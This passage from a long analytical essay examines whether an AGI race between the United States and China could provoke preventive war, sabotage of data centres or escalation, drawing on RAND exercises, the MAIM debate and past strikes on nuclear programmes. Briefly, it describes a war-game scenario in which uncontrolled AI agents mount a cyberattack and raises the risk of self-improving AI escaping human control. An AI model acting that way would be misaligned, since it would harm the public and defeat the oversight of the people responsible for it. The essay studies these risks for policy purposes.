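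Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, thinks the speed of the race is the danger, because competition leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security, and the consequences get worse as AI becomes more capable. In 2025 he forecast that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and would make cyberattacks and biological weapons much easier to develop. He also warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

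Whether a shorter race is safer depends partly on how much more dangerous each month of it would be. If a slow race lasts 60 months and has a 1 per cent chance of a disastrous misjudgement each month, the total risk is about 45 per cent. A 12-month race with a 3 per cent monthly chance is safer, with a total risk of about 31 per cent. At 5 per cent a month, the total is about 46 per cent and the faster race has no advantage. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that Kreps's argument holds only if the monthly danger rises by a smaller factor than the race shortens.

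A faster shift in power could greatly raise the risk of a first strike, because it leaves less time to agree on concessions and check alarming reports. It also makes any given delay in intelligence more serious. Kreps's case for transparency is stronger than her case for speed, since better information could prevent mistaken attacks however fast power shifts.

Speed and transparency may also be hard to combine. The volume's editors ask whether competition would make a shared understanding less likely, and Anthropic's removal of evidence from METR's assessment suggests it could. Transparency can also confirm a rival's worst fears.

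Mueller's point that beliefs drive decisions for war applies to s, h and e. All three probabilities are a government's estimates, so a persuasive but mistaken briefing could have the same effect on its decision as a real breakthrough.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that belief in a lasting first-mover advantage is dangerous. Public claims that the first country to get AGI will dominate the world may help companies win government support at home, but they also give foreign governments a reason to consider an attack.

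Uncertainty can either discourage or encourage preventive action against AI programmes, according to a summary of a RAND paper, *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*. Leaders who doubt that AGI will matter have little reason to risk an attack, but those who already fear it may treat the lack of clear evidence as a reason not to wait.

### How officials might use uncertain evidence

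RAND has run a series of exercises called "Day After AGI" to test how people might reason about such a situation. In each one, ten to sixteen participants play senior American officials for two hours and recommend to the president how to respond. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots.

The participants first received intelligence that China's leaders had decided to spend $200 billion trying to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a performance threshold it considered AGI, and asked the government for help. The participants therefore had to assess two technical claims, one from a rival government and one from a company with something to gain.

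Participants disagreed about how China could endanger the United States by getting AGI first, and wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last. Those who believed in such an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

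These results support Mueller's emphasis on beliefs, since participants who faced the same events gave different advice. They also suggest that officials who expect a lasting advantage may be the most inclined to skip the checks that could correct a mistake. But the participants all played American officials and knew that no one would die, so the exercises cannot show how Chinese leaders would reason or how often a real government would choose force.

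An episode in 2026 shows how AI can introduce errors into intelligence about a rival. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), four anonymous sources told CNN that American forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East after an intelligence report wrongly identified its cargo as components for nuclear weapons. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) adds that an analyst had used a chatbot to assess the cargo, and that officials found the error shortly before the operation, which was to take place during the war with Iran.

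Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, treats this as a narrow escape from a war that could have ended the human species. The known facts support only the conclusion that the United States came close to boarding a ship by force because of a false report, and that someone caught the mistake in time. Whether China would have responded with force is unknown.

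Even so, the episode matters for judgements about AI programmes, because a claim that a rival's AI has begun to improve itself would be much harder to check than a cargo, which inspectors can eventually examine. AI tools could also make separate reports less independent than they seem. In the earlier example, two independent alarms raised the probability of a hidden project from 10 to 90 per cent. If two analysts relied on the same chatbot and it made the same mistake for both, the second alarm would add no information, and the probability would stay at 50 per cent, where the first alarm had left it.

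### Attacking for fear of being attacked

In a crisis, a government that has no wish to stop a rival's AI programme may still attack because it expects the rival to attack first. Suppose each government would suffer 60 units of harm if it struck first, 100 if it were struck first, and none if neither attacked. Striking would then be the better choice only if a government thought the other was more than 60 per cent likely to strike.

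If AI made a first strike more effective, the loss from striking first might fall to 30. The government would then attack if it put the chance of being attacked above 30 per cent. It would also know that its rival's threshold had fallen, which would feed the reciprocal fear that worries Fearon. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models competition between the United States and China as a game and similarly finds that the option of pre-emptive strikes makes it less stable.

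A preventive attack could start such a crisis. If a laggard's cyberattack shut down several data centres, the leader might not know whether the laggard wanted to delay the leader's AI research or was preparing a wider war. If the leader then put its forces on alert, the laggard might conclude that retaliation was coming and act first.

The attacker might not be a state. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of another "Day After AGI" scenario, Robot Insurgency. The scenario begins with a huge cyberattack on the United States, and the government cannot identify the source. About a week later in the game, investigators conclude that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible.

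Before they learned this, participants wanted very different responses, many of them incompatible, depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Retaliating against China, for example, would make it harder to get China's help against AI agents spreading through both countries' networks. A government that felt it had to respond within hours could start a war with a country that had done nothing.

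Mueller points out that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations can remain covert, which weakens deterrence because the victim may not know whom to punish. The victim could also punish the wrong country. The participants in Robot Insurgency therefore wanted the government to be able to trace an attack and analyse the AI involved quickly. They noted that most of the necessary experts work for private companies, and that the government would need information from the owners of the affected networks. In a real crisis, China might have to decide whether to believe an explanation from the American companies whose progress it feared.

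## Sabotage and limited attacks on AI projects

Short of full war, a government can use spies to copy a rival's AI models, hackers to corrupt its research, agents to damage its buildings, or missiles to destroy them. Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues distinguishes such attacks by how extreme they are and how easily the victim can identify the attacker. A government that wants to stay anonymous will usually have to settle for doing less damage, because smaller attacks are easier to hide.

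### From espionage to missile strikes

The entries below are rough judgements, because governments have little experience of such attacks outside wartime.

| Action | Can the attacker deny it? | Effect on the project | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing models and research | Often | None directly, but the thief catches up | Low |
| Secretly corrupting software or training | Often | Lost time, and doubt about the finished model | Low to moderate |
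| Shutting down data centres by cyberattack | Sometimes | Days or weeks of disruption | Moderate |
| Physical sabotage or attacks on staff | Sometimes | Weeks or months of disruption | High |
| Conventional missile strikes | No | Many months, if the strikes are widespread | Very high |

A country that relies on stolen AI research needs the leader to keep producing it, so Mueller thinks sabotage could look counterproductive to China if it were content to follow. But a spy who can read a company's files may also be able to change them, and a company that finds an intruder may not know whether the intruder meant to steal research or sabotage it.

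Secret sabotage is also a poor way to send a warning. If an attacker spoils a training run (the long computation that produces a model), the developers may blame their own mistake. The attacker then gains time, but the rival does not learn what the attacker will not tolerate.

Small attacks also become harder to deny as they add up. Suppose each one delays the leader by two weeks and has a 10 per cent chance of exposing the attacker. Wiping out a six-month lead would take 13 attacks, and the chance of being exposed at least once would be 1 − 0.9<sup>13</sup>, or about 75 per cent.

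A state that attacks with missiles gives up deniability. Mueller thinks no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, because American sensors would detect the attack and very few states could carry it out. The victim would also have to decide how to respond before it knew whether the missiles carried nuclear warheads.

Data centres have already become targets in wartime, which *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes as a new front. The day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran in 2026, Iran sent drones against American-owned data centres in the Gulf (MSN, *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone*, 2026). *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (CNN, 2026) describes the attacks as part of an Iranian strategy of answering military strength with economic pain. In October, Ukrainian drones disabled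 three data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres (Council on Foreign Relations, *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*). Ukraine appears to have aimed to hold back Russian AI (KSL, *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*).

These attacks show that fairly cheap weapons can disable very expensive buildings. They are weak evidence that a great power would do the same in peacetime, because the attackers were already at war and had much less to lose by attacking another kind of target.

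### The case for deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that states use the threat of such attacks to deter one another from seeking AI dominance. They named the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. A state has less reason to seek dominance if it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

Later that year, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja defended the proposal against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that a state with the only superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and that no rival would rely on its promise to use them peacefully. Rivals would have a reason to intervene even if they did trust the leader, because AI that designs its own successors with little human supervision might escape everyone's control and threaten the leader's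 allies as much as its enemies.

The projects are also fragile. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja consider security at most AI companies remarkably lax, and think a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Companies could fix many of these weaknesses, but would rather spend the time and money on research. Disrupting a project therefore costs much less than building or protecting it.

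The threat of sabotage would apply to an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does research and development with no human involvement. Rivals would start with mild disruption and escalate if the project continued. Meanwhile, they would discuss what they were unwilling to accept and eventually let each other verify compliance.

Nuclear deterrence relies on threatening to punish an attacker afterwards, whereas MAIM relies on threatening to deprive the leading state of the AI it is trying to build. MAIM can therefore work even if that state never learns who sabotaged its project, which answers critics who object that sabotage is hard to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja call such an attack pre-emption, although by the usual definitions it would be preventive.

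### Whether the leader would hold back

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a reply from RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails.

Suppose the leader values a successful bid for dominance at 100 and holding back at 40. If successful sabotage would also leave it with 40, it should bid however likely sabotage is. If sabotage would leave it with 20, it should bid only if the chance of successful sabotage is below 75 per cent. If sabotage would leave it with nothing, that limit falls to 60 per cent.

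The objection is strong if rivals demand an end to advanced AI in general, but weaker if they demand only that people stay involved in the research. A country that met the narrower demand would keep its commercial AI, whereas one that refused might lose data centres that serve millions of customers to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even a leader determined to go ahead would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. They do not claim that the threat of sabotage would always stop such a leader from trying.

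Rehman and colleagues also call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the phrase better describes the bid for dominance, and that other states could consider such a bid an act of war. But in Walzer's view, growth in a rival's power does not by itself justify an attack. An American company that automates its research to make money might not consider this a bid for dominance.

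### Whether rivals could act in time

Mazarr's later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats RAND's objection that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This matters less here than in an attack on a nuclear arsenal, because one surviving submarine can destroy cities, while one surviving data centre only allows research to continue more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja also rely mainly on cyberattacks and supply chains, which do not require a strike on every site. But the objection does show that if these methods fail, the attacker may have no way to stop the project without coming close to nuclear war.

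Timing is a harder problem. A leader that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could probably block the attack, which would make the threat useless when it was most needed. Hendrycks and Khoja would therefore have rivals act when the recursion begins, and they cite projections that superintelligence would then take months or years. They report that another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it might take only days or weeks. A rival whose information is four months old would still have 14 months to respond if the recursion takes 18 months, but would learn of a three-month recursion only after it had finished.

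A government that feared being too late would have to act on an earlier, less certain sign. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. Full automation of research is a better line than "AGI", but a company could stay just short of it by keeping a few employees to approve whatever the AI proposed.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague red line can also deter. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. But a company that gradually automates its research may not know it is doing something dangerous, whereas a government that attacks a power grid does.

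RAND's most serious criticism of MAIM is that it would leave each side searching the other's AI work for signs of danger "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information and sudden breakthroughs make war more likely, but blame the race to superintelligence rather than their proposal. They are right that the danger would exist anyway, but a standing policy of sabotage could make it worse, because each government would want hidden access to the other's networks, ready for use, and would treat any access it discovered as a possible attack. The transparency they recommend would reduce the problem if rivals that expected sabotage were willing to show each other where their data centres were and what they were doing.

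Mazarr also rejects the idea of a sudden bid for dominance. He expects superintelligence to come through "a thousand incremental steps" and to reach some fields long before others. If he is right, no single moment would give one side complete superiority or justify an attack. He allows that this could change if there were a single profound threshold, or if leaders believed there was one.

### How much delay an attack would buy

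An AI model is a file containing billions of numbers, known as weights, and a company can keep copies in several places. Destroying one data centre does not destroy the copies elsewhere, the research methods or the staff's knowledge. However, Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres permanently destroyed some customers' data (Tangermann, 2026, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*). A developer could easily avoid the risk of losing its most valuable model this way by storing copies in more than one building.

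Buildings and chips take longer to replace. MSN reports that Amazon's damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months after the Iranian drones struck, and that the company had given no date for completing repairs. It told customers to move their data to other regions. Repairs might go faster in a country at peace, or more slowly if an attack had also destroyed power equipment and chip supplies.

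Tadepalli's formula for software progress gives a rough estimate of the delay. The following figures assume the leader loses part of its research computing for a year but keeps all its staff. If AI does all the research, losing chips also reduces the labour.

| Research computing lost for a year | Delay if people do the research | Delay if AI does all the research |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 1.5 months | 3 months |
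| 50 per cent | 3.2 months | 6 months |
| 90 per cent | 7.7 months | 10.8 months |

An attack therefore causes more delay once AI has taken over the research, which is also when the attacker has the least time to spare. A rival six months behind could catch up if it destroyed 90 per cent of the leader's research computing and suffered no similar damage in return. Destroying a quarter would make an enemy of the leader and still leave the rival behind.

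The real delay could be much shorter. If a leading AI project uses half its chips to serve customers, it could lose half its chips, cut those customers off, and continue its research at full speed. A successful attack on the models might cause more lasting trouble, because a company that found one corrupted file would have to check every copy before trusting its AI again.

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM would hold off a destabilising bid for superintelligence for some years, until states could agree on something more stable. One attack would probably not delay it that long. The attacker would have to strike repeatedly, cut off the supply of chips, or use the first few months of delay to reach an agreement.

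### How sabotage could become war

Mueller expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter, because everyone can see how destructive they would be. Limited attacks look safer and less destructive, but a small war can grow into a large one. Suppose a cyberattack could lead to physical sabotage, then missile strikes, then nuclear use. If each step has a 20 per cent chance of leading to the next, the chance that a cyberattack ends in nuclear use is 0.8 per cent. If each step has a 50 per cent chance, the overall chance rises to 12.5 per cent.

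Several things could make a limited attack more likely to escalate. Data centres serve many customers at once, so an attack aimed at AI research may also interrupt banks, hospitals or government offices. Yandex, for instance, provides cloud services across Russian society. If such services fail, the victim may conclude that the attacker is at war with the whole country. Deaths would make it harder for the victim's government to defend restraint at home. A cyberattack that accidentally disabled military systems could look like preparation for a larger assault.

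Hendrycks and Khoja see gradual escalation as a form of communication, because the leader would learn from early, mild attacks that it had gone too far while there was still time to negotiate. But early attacks also reveal how the attacker got in. If the leader repairs those weaknesses, the attacker has fewer mild options left and has to do more damage if it still wants to stop the project.

### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

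According to Mueller, a country can try to prevent an attack on its AI projects by protecting them, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring its rivals.

Protection includes active defences, concealment, stronger buildings and software, and spare capacity that lets work continue elsewhere. It doesn't depend on a rival believing threats. But the country pays most of the cost in advance, and an attacker can look for any remaining weak point. Protection also works poorly against attacks that cost almost nothing. If success is worth 50 to the attacker and an attempt costs 10, it will attack only when the chance of success is above 20 per cent. If an attempt costs 0.5, a chance above 1 per cent is enough. Mueller also counts attacks on the rival's means of attacking as protection, but these could easily start the war they were meant to prevent.

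Retaliation may be cheaper, since great powers already maintain large armed forces. But Mueller doubts that threatening to damage the attacker's AI in return would be enough. A state that was losing the race might gladly give up its own weaker programme to cripple a stronger one. The leading state would have to threaten something more painful, and its rival might doubt that it would risk a wider war over a few damaged data centres. Putting the data centres near large civilian populations would make retaliation more believable, but it would also make any attack deadlier.

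Reassurance is meant to make peace more attractive. Mueller attributes Japan's 1941 attack on the United States to strategic desperation, and he thinks Chinese leaders facing decisive defeat in AI might feel the same way. Joint development with Chinese firms or greater openness about American plans might ease that fear. So might an international project that excluded China, if China expected America's allies to be a moderating influence. The leading country could even deliberately leave its AI projects open to attack. That would reassure a rival only if the rival believed it could do enough damage to deter misconduct, which is doubtful when American AI is spread across many private companies.

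These approaches can conflict. A country cannot both fully protect its data centres and leave them vulnerable as reassurance to other countries, and sharing technology may help a rival attack. Mueller therefore favours measures that serve one purpose without undermining the others, above all the ability to trace an attack. Spare capacity also gives a country little new power to attack anyone, although the companies that would have to pay for it may refuse.

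### AGI Rideout and the problem with hardening

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy relies mainly on protection. They model it on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare countermeasures to rivals' possible military uses of AI. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the AI race turns out, rather than to win the race or slow it.

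An unsigned review, *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), lists the measures, including dispersal, redundancy, protection of personnel, a new intelligence centre for AI and an agency to speed up countermeasures. The reviewer doubts that all this would be cheap or that new agencies would respond quickly.

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, is similar. The United States and China would watch each other closely, keep up in AI, make their societies and data centres harder to disrupt, and promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because it depends on both sides being ready to strike first, whereas peace then depended on neither side being able to gain by doing so.

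MAIM's supporters advise against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. This is their strongest point against RAND, because hardening may remove a rival's milder options and leave the violent ones. Suppose China expects a loss of 50 under American domination. A cyberattack brings a loss of 5, including the risk of retaliation, and works 60 per cent of the time. A missile strike brings a loss of 30 and works 70 per cent of the time. China's expected loss is then 50 if it does nothing, 25 if it launches the cyberattack (5 plus 40 per cent of 50) and 45 if it launches the missile strike (30 plus 30 per cent of 50).

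| American protection | If China does nothing | Cyberattack | Missile strike | Best choice for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 25 | 45 | Cyberattack |
| Cyberattack works only 5 per cent of the time | 50 | 52.5 | 45 | Missile strike |
| Missile strike also works only 30 per cent of the time | 50 | 52.5 | 65 | Do nothing |

If a project improves only its cybersecurity, China launches a missile strike instead of a cyberattack. Protecting the project against both prevents an attack, but so would a greater fear of nuclear retaliation. If that fear raised the penalty China attaches to a missile strike from 30 to 40, its expected loss from striking a project with no physical protection would be 55, and it would do nothing. The nuclear deterrent already exists, so the case for hardening is stronger than it appears from the middle row. But a government that expected to lose 200 under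 American domination would still strike, because its expected loss from the strike would be only 100.

Protection also takes time to build, so a rival that saw American companies moving their computers into fortified sites would have a reason to interfere before the work was finished. If a country kept hardening its sites after warnings and mild sabotage, Hendrycks and Khoja would treat that as confirmation of hostile intent. A review of AGI Rideout warns that Beijing could mistake defensive measures for preparations to pull far ahead. But companies also have to protect themselves from criminals, spies and attacks like those on data centres in 2026, so better security is weak evidence of a plan to dominate the world.

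Resilience has a different effect when the lagging country builds it. If China made its power grid, military communications and industry harder to disrupt, it would have less to fear from American AI and less reason to attack American data centres. The reviewer's main objection is that if AI improved itself fast enough, a country that survived the transition might still become unable to compete later.

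## What past attacks on nuclear programmes show

No great power is known to have attacked a rival's AI projects in peacetime, so the closest historical evidence comes from nuclear weapons programmes. Governments have often expected a rival's bomb to shift the balance of power permanently, and they usually had years to decide whether to prevent it by force. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear sites or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most of these attacks came during wars already under way. Other governments planned attacks but decided against them.

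### The Soviet bomb

From 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly. This is the clearest historical example of a monopoly about to end, and it bears on Burdette and Demelash's view that a state would be more likely to go to war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it sounds. In 1947 the United States had only about a dozen atomic bombs, and the Soviet army was in the middle of Europe. American officials also thought they had more time. Three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

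Some Americans still called for preventive war after their country's nuclear monopoly ended, while the United States was still far ahead. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the country should be willing to start a war to "compel cooperation for peace". The government disowned the speech. Days later the air force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week.

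President Truman's advisers argued against a preventive war on the Soviet Union in NSC-68, a secret strategy paper of April 1950. They expected an atomic attack to do great damage without making the Soviet government surrender. Soviet forces could then overrun most of Europe and Asia, and America's allies would suffer terribly in the long war that followed. The advisers also thought that many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant. Eisenhower returned to the question in 1953, when he was worried about the cost of endless deterrence, but his government's basic policy paper rejected preventive war at the end of 1954.

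The American government expected a Soviet bomb to cause a large shift in power and still judged war to be worse. It also had reason to think it could tolerate the bomb, because it would remain the stronger side for years. A state that expected a rival's AI to leave it defenceless would not have that reason for restraint.

### China's bomb

Mao Zedong authorised a full nuclear weapons programme in January 1955. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reports that President Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s. He wondered aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy China's few nuclear sites. His officials studied air raids, commando raids from Taiwan and joint action with the Soviet Union. In December 1963, after Kennedy's death, the American military chiefs completed a plan for conventional bombing. The plan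 needed so many flights that the chiefs suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did the first thorough analysis of what a Chinese bomb would change. He concluded in 1963 that it would not alter the real balance of power in Asia. American weapons could reach China but Chinese weapons could not reach the United States, and China's leaders seemed to want the bomb mainly to deter an attack. He thought the United States could offset most of the political effects by reassuring its Asian allies.

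In April 1964 Johnson finished a second study, on the use of force. He argued that a successful attack would remove one motive for India and Japan to build their own bombs. But American intelligence might not have found all the targets, China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and an unprovoked attack would be very unpopular abroad. An attack would set China's programme back perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground with better air defences. George Rathjens, a critic in the government, replied that Johnson had underestimated the danger, because losing two or three major cities would devastate the United States far more than China.

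On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided it was better to let China test a nuclear weapon than to attack without provocation. They left open the option of striking China's nuclear sites if war broke out for another reason. Johnson agreed, and also approved a last approach to Moscow. The Soviet ambassador replied that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against either superpower. Johnson had other reasons for caution, as he was running for election as the candidate of peace and was anxious to avoid a war with China over Vietnam.

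China exploded its first bomb on 16 October. In August, American analysts had predicted that China would not test before the end of the year, because they assumed the bomb would use plutonium. It used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that they thought was behind schedule. Robert Johnson thought a sabotage team might be able to destroy the suspected plutonium reactor at Baotou, but a raid on that site alone would have left the Lanzhou plant working.

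Robert Johnson's forecast of Chinese behaviour proved more accurate than Kennedy's. On the day of its first nuclear test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and Burr and Richelson think the test may even have hastened the later improvement in relations with Washington. But Johnson could be calm partly because the United States would stay far stronger than China. A Chinese official writing a similar study of American superintelligence could not assume that China would keep such a lead.

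The Soviet Union, which had refused to help the United States attack China's nuclear programme, considered attacking it alone in 1969. Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border, and China by then had a small nuclear arsenal. Moscow threatened China's nuclear sites in August, but the two governments opened talks that autumn and no attack followed. This is one of the few cases in which a nuclear power seriously considered a preventive strike on another's programme.

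Fuhrmann describes other plans that governments abandoned. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute, partly because officials feared international condemnation. In 1994 the United States was prepared to risk war to stop North Korea's programme, but the two countries reached an agreement instead. North Korea first tested a bomb twelve years later, in 2006. That is more than twice the delay that Robert Johnson had expected from bombing China, but nobody knows how fast North Korea would have moved without the agreement, so the full twelve years cannot be attributed to it.

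### Osirak, 1981

Iraq bought the Osirak reactor from France, officially for peaceful research, and accepted international inspections of it. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, did not trust these limits. He said that Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and caused "another Holocaust". Iraq had already fought Israel in 1948 and 1973.

*The Begin Doctrine*, a paper from the Israeli security institute INSS, lists the drawbacks a government must weigh before such a raid. Other countries may impose sanctions, and the enemy may retaliate with missiles or all-out war. The attacker also gives up the chance of a less drastic solution, such as a change of regime or the kind of diplomacy that ended Libya's nuclear programme. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the risk of war was lower than usual because Iraq was already fighting Iran. Iranian aircraft had bombed the reactor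 the year before and done little damage.

Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The raid's effect on Iraq's pursuit of a bomb is much harder to judge.

Using new Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack on Osirak led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme, but also forced it onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was very inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that a preventive attack can increase the long-term danger from the target.

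Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* adds that Saddam committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money to the main nuclear site, and that work on the weapon itself had begun by 1987. It calls this outcome the "preventive war paradox", the political scientist Scott Silverstone's term for a militarily successful attack that leaves the attacker less secure later.

Iraq's nuclear programme ended only because the country invaded Kuwait and lost the 1991 war. Bombing alone did not destroy it, because many bombs missed and the United States didn't know where some sites were or that they existed. After its defeat, Iraq had to let in United Nations inspectors, who found and dismantled most of what remained.

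Defenders of the 1981 raid can still argue that it gained Israel ten years, and that Iraq might have obtained plutonium from the reactor if Israel had left it alone. But France and the inspectors might have noticed this and cut off the fuel. The evidence that the raid strengthened Saddam's motive is better than the evidence about what he would have done without the raid.

### Syria, 2007

In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the air force could easily destroy the target, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or a public justification would cause "severe blowback". He refused, and Israel bombed the reactor on its own that September.

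Israel and the United States knew about the same building but reached different decisions, largely because a Syrian bomb would have threatened Israel much more. The raid also had less serious consequences than Bush had expected. Few leaders condemned it, and Syria bulldozed the site, apparently to hide what had been there.

*Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the American think tank CSIS, notes that Syria did not rebuild its reactor after the attack. This is the best example of a preventive attack that achieved its aim without a larger war. But the case was unusually easy, because Syria relied on foreign help and on a single reactor that had not started operating, and a civil war began there less than four years later.

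### Iran since June 2025

Iran had a much larger programme, with several enrichment plants, some deep underground. Israel attacked it on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined later in the 12-day campaign. CSIS's *Why the United States Acted Now Against Iran* gives three reasons for the timing of the American strike: Iran was closer than ever to being able to make a bomb, it had walked away from negotiations, and its air defences were in ruins. If the United States waited, the threat might grow and the chance to strike might pass.

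Seven American bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Iran's enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow, and a submarine fired about two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan. Israel did most of the damage over the whole campaign and killed more than two dozen military commanders and nuclear scientists. Iranian missiles killed 28 people in Israel, according to *Assessing the Fallout of Israel-U.S. Strikes on Iran* by NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group.

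Estimates of the delay differed widely. President Trump said that the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. Israel's atomic energy commission put the setback at many years. A leaked American intelligence assessment put it at several months. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) reported that the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, also thought it might be months.

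CSIS points out that these people were partly answering different questions. Rebuilding the whole programme would take much longer than making one bomb from uranium Iran had already enriched. Two arms control specialists, James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis, thought Iran could still make a bomb within a year.

The attacks also made Iran's programme harder to monitor. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began and had withdrawn its inspectors by the end of June, as Responsible Statecraft's *What do we actually know about Iran's nuclear program?* recounts. Iran had told the agency on 12 June about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the bombing began the next day, when inspectors were due to visit, and they have never seen the plant. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where it was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly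 concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in 2026, and preventing an Iranian bomb was the first of Trump's stated reasons. After more than five months, officials and experts said the war might have slowed the programme but had not stopped it (Jakes, *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran’s Nuclear Program. Here’s Where That Stands*, 2026). Iran appeared to have kept about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which would be enough for nine or ten bombs after a few weeks' further processing. But that estimate dates from the day the earlier campaign began, and the IAEA cannot establish how much there is now or where it is (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026).

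The consequences have been far worse than in 1981 or 2007. By late August, Iran was still disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and the war was draining American military stocks (Ben Ari, *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted*, 2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reported in July that American intelligence analysts did not expect the strikes to soften Iran's position. In September, a new report raised alarm about another site, Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike (Al-Monitor, *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?*, 2026).

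Iran told the IAEA in November that talks about monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack (The New Indian Express, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). It also raised the possibility of enriching uranium to 90 per cent, the level normally used in weapons (Stephen N R, *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that inspections resume (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, 2026).

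The strikes may well have gained time, though nobody outside Iran can say how much. Seventeen months after the first attack, the four governments were complaining about unverified uranium, not a finished bomb. A government that attacks because it fears a hidden capability may know even less about that capability afterwards, and so have a stronger reason to attack again.

### When governments choose force

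In the main statistical study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case they could identify between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They then tested which conditions made this more likely.

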